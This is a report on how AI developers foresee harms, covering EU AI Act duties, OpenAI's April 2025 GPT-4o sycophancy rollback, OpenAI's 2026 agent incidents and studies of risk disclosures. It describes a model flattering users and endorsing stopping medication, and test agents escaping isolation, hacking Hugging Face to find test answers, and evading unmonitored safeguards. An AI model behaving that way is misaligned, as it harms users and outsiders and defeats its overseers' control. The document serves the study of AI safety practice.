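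The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient.

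*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so there is still no finding on whether anyone's scenarios were good enough.

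It isn't clear whether the Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think that exemption includes testing before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models a company never releases. The dispute affects whether a company has a legal duty to write scenarios about what a model might do inside its own laboratory.

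The public can't easily judge the scenarios either. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. No company appears to have published a complete set of scenarios written for the Code. Some should be withheld because publishing a detailed route to a biological weapon would be dangerous, but that reason is much weaker for a scenario about lonely users.

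### Does the law reward looking?

If a company searches for harms and finds some, it then has a document showing that it knew about them. Whether the law makes the search worthwhile depends largely on what "foreseeable" means.

On one reading, the law gives suppliers a reason to look for risks. The duty for high-risk systems covers foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so a supplier can't defend itself by saying that nobody at the company thought of a risk that a reasonable supplier would have foreseen. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann likewise reads the Act as requiring companies to anticipate foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art.

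A company also can't safely assume that matching its competitors will be enough. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. But the Code often requires signatories to meet the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice.

The Code is also meant to make signatories less afraid of keeping records. They recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that they have to collect relevant information beforehand because it may be scattered or lost by the time an incident occurs.

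On the other reading, writing down a harm mainly creates legal problems for the company. It can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It has to reduce the risk or justify leaving it alone, and the AI Office can demand the paperwork. An injured patient's lawyer would also want that paperwork. The Code's reassurance covers reports of actual incidents but not hypothetical scenarios, and a voluntary code doesn't bind a court hearing a claim for damages.

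An appendix to the Code gives companies a more specific reason to imagine fewer scenarios. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if several conditions are met, including that the company doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for the risk in question. If the new model qualifies, the company has less to do. For instance, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model to help monitor that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly updates to its report.

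If an employee thinks of a new scenario, the company could therefore lose this exemption, which gives it an incentive not to look for one. The other conditions limit that incentive. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. A big jump in capability would usually rule out the exemption even if nobody thought of a new scenario. The incentive matters more for modest updates, where the team may already be inclined to think that little has changed.

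There is little evidence of how companies respond. Martelaro and colleagues heard of companies that avoided looking for hazards for fear of blame, but that was before the Act existed. A more recent case is OpenAI's report on a break-in by its agents. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI recorded seeing models escaping their test environment in late May and letting the evaluation continue. Such an admission could help a regulator argue that the company should have foreseen what followed. But the break-in was already public, so the Commission's interest doesn't show that OpenAI suffered for its candour.

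The argument for looking for possible harms seems stronger for the four compulsory risks, because no signatory can claim that they came as a surprise. It is weaker for risks that a company has to find by itself, because its own notes may be the best proof that anyone could have foreseen the harm. The AI Office could reduce this problem by giving companies credit for a thorough search, including the scenarios they considered and rejected, and by closely questioning companies that submit suspiciously short lists.

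Voluntary guidance creates weaker versions of both incentives. In the mapping step of the American NIST framework, an organisation records why it is building a system, who is affected and which settings matter, but no regulator can fine it for omissions. Barrett and colleagues point out that courts or insurers may still expect companies to make reasonable use of the framework as part of taking due care. ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment guidance, is also voluntary, and neither document has a counterpart to the Code's four compulsory risks. But both start from a particular system and the people around it, whereas the Code is about models and large-scale harm. A clinic that followed either document would therefore have a reason to think about the daughter who writes for her father, while a company could follow the Code's whole safety and security chapter without considering her.

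## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model more sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval in unwanted ways, such as by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes. Companies rarely publish enough about a failed release for outsiders to work out where in the process a harm was missed, but OpenAI came closer than most with the two explanations it published that spring.

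### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

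Some of the replies were merely silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites reports of a more dangerous reply, in which the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

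In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress. In May, it wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

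For example, suppose a user announces that they have quit their job to open the cereal cafe. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on a signal that favours whatever users like, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the signal for being liked makes up 15% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.645. If two such signals each make up 15%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, so a test of adding either signal alone would not have revealed the problem.

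*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that in every model family it covers, validation of users jumped during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good answers. That stage normally comes before reinforcement learning, so a model may be inclined to flatter before any user rates its answers. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, which was about why one version was worse than the last.

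### Four checks and a decision

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
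| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

An A/B test compares users who get the new version with users who still have the old one. OpenAI lists it as the last check, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, report that the expert testing came last. In their account, the A/B test picked out a version known internally as HH, and the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried it and thought it was too eager to validate people. In both accounts, OpenAI had the testers' impressions before it decided to launch.

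OpenAI says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and calls this "the wrong call". Those signals probably outweighed the objection because they were figures from users, while the objection was a feeling among a few staff. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company had a less formal process for reviewing a model's general behaviour. According to four employees, people who had the HH version were also more likely to come back every day, and the product team had made the rate of daily return an important measure of success.

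The favourable data were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the A/B test. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test.

### A known failure

Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they replied to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They also analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, but not reliably.

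Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues came close to predicting it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for supporting harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users would reward such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, but the experiment used the same kind of feedback that OpenAI later added.

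OpenAI knew about the problem too. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Untested, and perhaps overruled

Someone had imagined the harm, and OpenAI had at least forbidden it. The clearest failure was in testing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and had not yet incorporated its research on emotional reliance into them. Its checks for frontier risks couldn't catch these problems either, because none of its tracked categories covers flattery or dependence.

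The people in charge may also have overruled a warning, depending on what the testers told them. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody brought up that discussion in the formal review. The decision-makers overruled a specific warning if they had read the channel, or a vague one if they had heard only that the model felt off. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release and what the company had known, and OpenAI's two explanations don't answer either question.

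OpenAI may have left the most serious form of the harm partly out of scope, since it wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus. Yet in March, its leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI had a rule against the behaviour and emails from some of the people it could affect, but there is no sign that anyone combined them into a harm scenario before the launch.

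### New rules for releases

In May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release checks.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
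- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI carried out at least some of this. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included results for sycophancy. When the company then made GPT-5 friendlier, it said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to a statement copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. It is harder to tell whether a tester's unease has ever stopped a launch.

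A release in August 2026 raised a similar conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports long test conversations with simulated users who talk about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway. It noted that bad replies on this subject hadn't increased in online experiments, and said it would investigate the difference. This was a better reason than in April 2025, because the experiments measured bad replies instead of popularity, and the test conversations were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI had again given more weight to data from live use than to an unfavourable check. The document has results for emotional reliance but no section on sycophancy.

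### Did sycophancy fall?

GPT-5 is probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found a smaller improvement. ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

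Other companies' models don't show a steady decline. Google's Gemini models got worse and then recovered, with average scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, according to *The Granularity Gap* (2026). *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Opus 5 at 1.77 and Opus 5.5 at 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The widest comparison is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They sent 60 messages about economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

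Their experiment with 1,500 people is also somewhat reassuring. Participants who talked to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot ended up less attached to their initial leaning than those who didn't talk to a chatbot. They also rated a more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, so user data need not always favour flattery. But these people were choosing investments or dividing money, and we can infer little from their average results about someone who has just stopped taking medication.

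### What a pre-mortem could have added

A pre-mortem in the week before the launch could have made the Model Behavior team's concerns more specific. The permission to speak that a pre-mortem gives would have added little, since team members had apparently spoken up already. If they had been asked to imagine that the update was popular but had been hurting people, someone might have described ChatGPT congratulating a user who says they have stopped taking their medication and feel wonderful.

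The team could test that by writing 200 messages in which users announce a risky decision, then counting the replies that approve without mentioning the risk. If the current version did this 30 times and HH did it 70 times, the team could report a rise from 15% to 35%, which is much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

The choice of test would still matter. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler asks what the results would have been if the company had tested for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, so a test written for the scenario would have been safer than a standard one. Comparing the update with the version already in use could also mislead, because that version was already sycophantic and a rise from 30% to 35% would have looked minor.

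The pre-mortem also couldn't have settled whose judgement counted for more. The product team could have accepted the 35% and replied that users preferred HH and came back more often. To stop the launch, somebody needed the authority to put the test result above the user data, which a pre-mortem doesn't provide. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch partly addresses this, but OpenAI didn't specify in its May account who decides when the evidence conflicts.

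The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Release first, roll back later

OpenAI argues that nobody can predict every problem, and that real use helps reveal subtle ones, such as changes in tone. The April update partly supports this. Within two days, users noticed what the company's checks had missed, much as they had with Tay and Bing Chat, and OpenAI then acted quickly. The programmer Simon Willison compared its May explanation to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)). In an outage, everybody notices the fault, and restoring the old version repairs most of the damage. For bad advice about cereal cafes, releasing quickly and rolling back is a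 reasonable substitute for foresight, and takes less work than months of testing.

Rolling back a model update can't undo permanent damage. Someone who stops taking medication on Friday may be seriously ill by Monday, and restoring the old version of ChatGPT won't reverse that.

It also depends on complaints. People who enjoy the flattery, or who believe a chatbot that calls them a prophet, have no reason to complain and may press the thumbs-up button. The users who objected in April were mostly those who noticed the problem.

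A rollback also works only if the older version doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI went back to its late-March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that the "last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to the April update, and some of the trouble came before or after the four days it was in use. Withdrawing the April update did not address any harm the March version was causing.

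Taking a model away can also hurt people. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users form such strong bonds with a model that companies should normally give them several months' notice before removing it. A company that follows this advice can't rely on a quick rollback once people have become attached.

Trying an update on fewer people first limits the damage but can miss rare harms. Suppose an update leads to a serious injury for one user in 200,000. A trial with 100,000 users has about a 60% chance of including no injuries. If 200 million people then use the update before the company withdraws it, about 1,000 are injured.

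## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and rehearsals for a disaster

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, reached outside systems while the company was still training or testing them. This showed that a model can hurt outsiders before its release, a risk that small trials and quick rollbacks don't address. Two of these incidents led OpenAI to hold up work on its most advanced models.

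### Harm before release

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

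A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the break-in to the most capable model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test and had to find and contain them.

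The other incident, on 20 September, was smaller. An agent in a training run got limited internet access that it shouldn't have had and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added two independent barriers. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, partly because of the July break-in.

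In July, OpenAI said it had paused its employees' use of a new model after incidents in which each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It then wrote new tests based on those incidents.

The same thing could happen at the clinic on a small scale. Suppose the supplier tests the booking assistant with invented patients but leaves it connected to the real appointment book. The assistant fills Monday morning with fake bookings, and real patients can't get appointments. A team that asks only what will happen after launch would miss this risk.

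### Listed, but not prepared for

People had already described this danger in general terms. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it, through theft, misuse by staff or the model's own actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts had warned for years that AI would one day carry out multi-step attacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed undermining safeguards as a research category. By December that year, the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI listed loss of control as a risk in its governance framework.

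These are kinds of risk. A harm scenario would be more specific, such as "A research model with its refusals turned down can't solve a hacking problem, so it breaks into another company to look for the answer." OpenAI's August account doesn't mention any such scenario from before July. But OpenAI had isolated the test, so somebody had clearly thought of part of it.

OpenAI's rules also suited this model badly. If the prototype was High but not Critical, the 2025 framework required safeguards to be ready only for a release, which OpenAI never planned. The May 2026 document covers released models and, "in some cases", models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. A prototype in a test doesn't obviously belong in either group.

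Being prepared takes more than an entry on a list. It means that a safeguard is running in the place where the harm could happen, and that someone knows what to do if the safeguard fails. OpenAI had several relevant safeguards in July, but most of them were somewhere else:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI had | What happened in the July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A closed environment that it had tested | The models got out |
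| Product safeguards | Classifiers and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI didn't apply them |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Coverage of many training runs and most internal coding work | It didn't cover these tests |
| Response plan | An existing plan for AI safety incidents | Early warnings didn't reach the people leading the response |

OpenAI left out some of the product safeguards because it wanted to find out the most its models could do, and a model that refuses to hack will do badly on a hacking test however skilled it is. That doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor can alert a person without changing the score.

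OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI would therefore have learned little from testing the released product about how the same model behaved in the laboratory.

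It looks like a pre-mortem could have found one cause of the incident. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, agents discussed tasks with each other without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand and asked what a very persistent agent would do with one. Cheating would have been easy to predict, because researchers have seen AI systems cheat on tests for at least a decade. The pre-mortem would also have needed to list where the agent might go to cheat.

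OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue, CyberScoop reported. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It fixed the problems it knew about and restarted the tests within days. The worst of the attack came between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

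According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. This wasn't quite a case of managers overruling a warning. Even when a company has listed a possible harm and seen it in a test, the team responding to an incident may not know about it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that linked the models to the break-in. According to Axios, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts can be true, since the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

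### Reviews before staff use and release

In August, OpenAI described its original framework as obsolete for models that can hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an aspiration for now, because models show new and complex behaviour as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

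A safety case forces a team to consider harm scenarios early because someone has to try to prove it wrong. Suppose the team claims that no agent in the next training run can harm an outside company. Its evidence is that attempts to break the isolation have failed and that the monitor caught 48 of 50 staged escapes. A reviewer then asks about the two it missed. If both happened while the monitor was overloaded, the team has to work out what an agent could do during an overload. That gives the team a written harm scenario before the run continues, when the setup is still fairly easy to change.

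Under the staged safeguards that OpenAI set out in November, a model also needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, covering both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 gives these details:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with no internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | Does it try to get round restrictions? Can staff monitor it? How does it behave on replayed coding work? |
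| Staff use | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Wider safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a look back at alerts from staff use |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse | None, but monitoring continues |

Reviewing a model before staff use it is a change of emphasis. OpenAI calls moving a model out of isolation a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company runs on. Someone now has to consider what the model could do with the company's source code before any employee gives it access.

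But the July prototype would have passed through neither review, because it never left research. Protection for such a model has to come from the isolation, the monitoring and whatever documentation OpenAI requires for training. Research use can also be more demanding than public use. OpenAI gives an example that few customers would ever match, in which 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

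The September incident was an early trial of the new arrangements. The isolation failed again, but this time monitoring was running and detected the agent within 15 minutes. A person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. In July, more than a week had passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to them.

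Two and a half hours is still a long time for agents that work this fast. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear from the published account whether the September alert was in that class. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

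Outsiders might notice scenarios that OpenAI's staff have missed, but what they can find depends on their access. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations in the November programme seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

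The July incident supports her complaint. In May, one team had seen something that the people in charge still didn't know about in July, and an evaluator who could talk only to approved staff might not have met that team. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

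### Rehearsing the day after

By the autumn, AI companies were also planning for an emergency that their safeguards failed to prevent. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with agents escaping from a company's own tests, or with an attacker misusing a model already available.

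An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that these "are not treated as inevitable". The discussions sound like tabletop exercises, although Curi doesn't use the term. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's reply makes sense as a description of what it believes, but an exercise may work better if participants temporarily treat the event as certain, as they do in a pre-mortem. The danger is that they keep believing it afterwards. Curi reports that many leading AI researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to twelve months. A company that has accepted this may focus on coping with the attack and neglect ways of stopping it.

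A response rehearsal assumes that prevention has already failed. Suppose the clinic's staff imagine discovering on a Sunday that the assistant has given routine appointments to twelve people with chest pain since Friday. While working out who would ring the patients, they realise that only the supplier can switch the assistant off, and only during office hours. Fixing that could save the eleventh and twelfth patients in a real incident, but it wouldn't prevent the error that sent the first one home.

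OpenAI could use the same method on its 30-minute rule. A facilitator could announce an alert at three in the morning, say that the researcher who understands the run is on a plane, and see whether anyone would stop an expensive job without asking. This would test the decision that the 35-second switch depends on. Such an exercise might also have exposed the July problem if the facilitator had given the May warning to one team and waited to see whether it reached another.

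It is hard to tell how much such exercises improve real responses, because disasters are rare and nobody knows how the response would have gone without the practice. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days rehearsing for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and stranded large numbers of people. Hurricane Katrina did much the same thirteen months later, and the authorities still failed many of the people who couldn't get out. The response might have been worse without the rehearsal, but the case shows that practicing for a realistic scenario doesn't guarantee that resources such as buses will be available when they are needed.

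OpenAI's own experience is weaker evidence. In June 2024, it joined a US government exercise in which more than 50 experts spent four hours on an AI security incident and on how government and industry would share information about such threats (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In late April 2026, its executives joined those of other companies in a US Army exercise (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). About a month later, the first warnings from OpenAI's agents failed to reach the right people. But the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences, so its exercise was hardly practice for passing a warning between two teams at OpenAI.

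After-action reports such as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential*, on exercises about an imagined robot insurgency, can preserve what participants learned. Testing whether the exercises improved their responses requires observing them in a later emergency, or at least in an unannounced drill.

It is unclear whether the exercises in Curi's report are meant to protect the public or the companies. The planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down, and the work focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. The public could benefit if this leads to better emergency laws, but the companies also benefit from influencing what those laws require of them.

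People affected by the attack would need other things first. If it shut off a city's water, somebody would have to stop the agents, tell the water company what they had done, and get supplies to hospitals and to people who can't leave home. A company that had only practiced handling angry senators might not know whom to call at the water company. OpenAI's spokesperson gave no details about its "range of potential scenarios", which may well include some of this.

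## Listed risks compared with recorded harms

A company that handles one release badly may have handled many others well, so researchers have to compare many lists of risks with many recorded harms to find out how good developers' lists usually are. They have tried this in two studies of public documents, one using the notes that developers publish with their models and the other using companies' reports to investors.

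### Half a million model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. They found sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of those had nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the site's blank template in place.

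Many developers had also copied their risk section from another card, and removing the copies left 2,672 cards. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out each risk and rewrite it as a short phrase, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". They then merged entries that meant the same thing, first with software and then by hand, which left 2,863 different risks. On a sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's choices agreed with human ones 90% of the time.

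Rao and colleagues compared the developers' risks with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which consists mainly of news reports, and with 967 risks that MIT researchers had gathered from 43 published frameworks. They used GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into MIT's seven categories. GPT-4o sorted each item three times, and Rao and colleagues kept a category only if it came up at least twice.

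The developers' column in this table counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the other categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
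| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias (44%) and about models that don't work properly (37%). These were also the two largest categories of incident, at 27% and 24%, so developers were worrying about real problems. But they wrote very little about deliberate misuse, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars.

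The developer of a text-to-video model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". This describes what the model can do, but not who would use the faces, against whom or how. A harm scenario would have included the fraudster and the immigrant, and might have prompted someone to consider a mitigation.

Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot for both developers and researchers, who probably overlook it because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. The evidence is much stronger for developers, because malicious use makes up 22% of recorded incidents but only 4% of the risks they listed, compared with 17% of those researchers listed.

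Comparing shares also has a basic weakness, because a share measures attention rather than coverage. If developers add a thousand complaints about software bugs, the share for fraud falls even if they list fraud as often as before. The study also did not match any card with the later history of the same model. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, while the incidents include a warehouse robot bursting a can of bear spray and injuring workers, which a language model's developer would have had no reason to list.

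### Incidents and reports to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to publish their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They may be liable if they mislead investors. Their filings are dated, so researchers can check what a company had disclosed before something went wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared each company's filings with its own AI incidents.

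They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted both into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed an annual report beforehand and another regular report afterwards. These incidents fall into four groups:

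| Group | Had the company disclosed this type of risk before the incident? | Did it disclose it afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk and did so again, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. This counts as missed because Alphabet hadn't disclosed that type of risk beforehand and didn't in its next filing.

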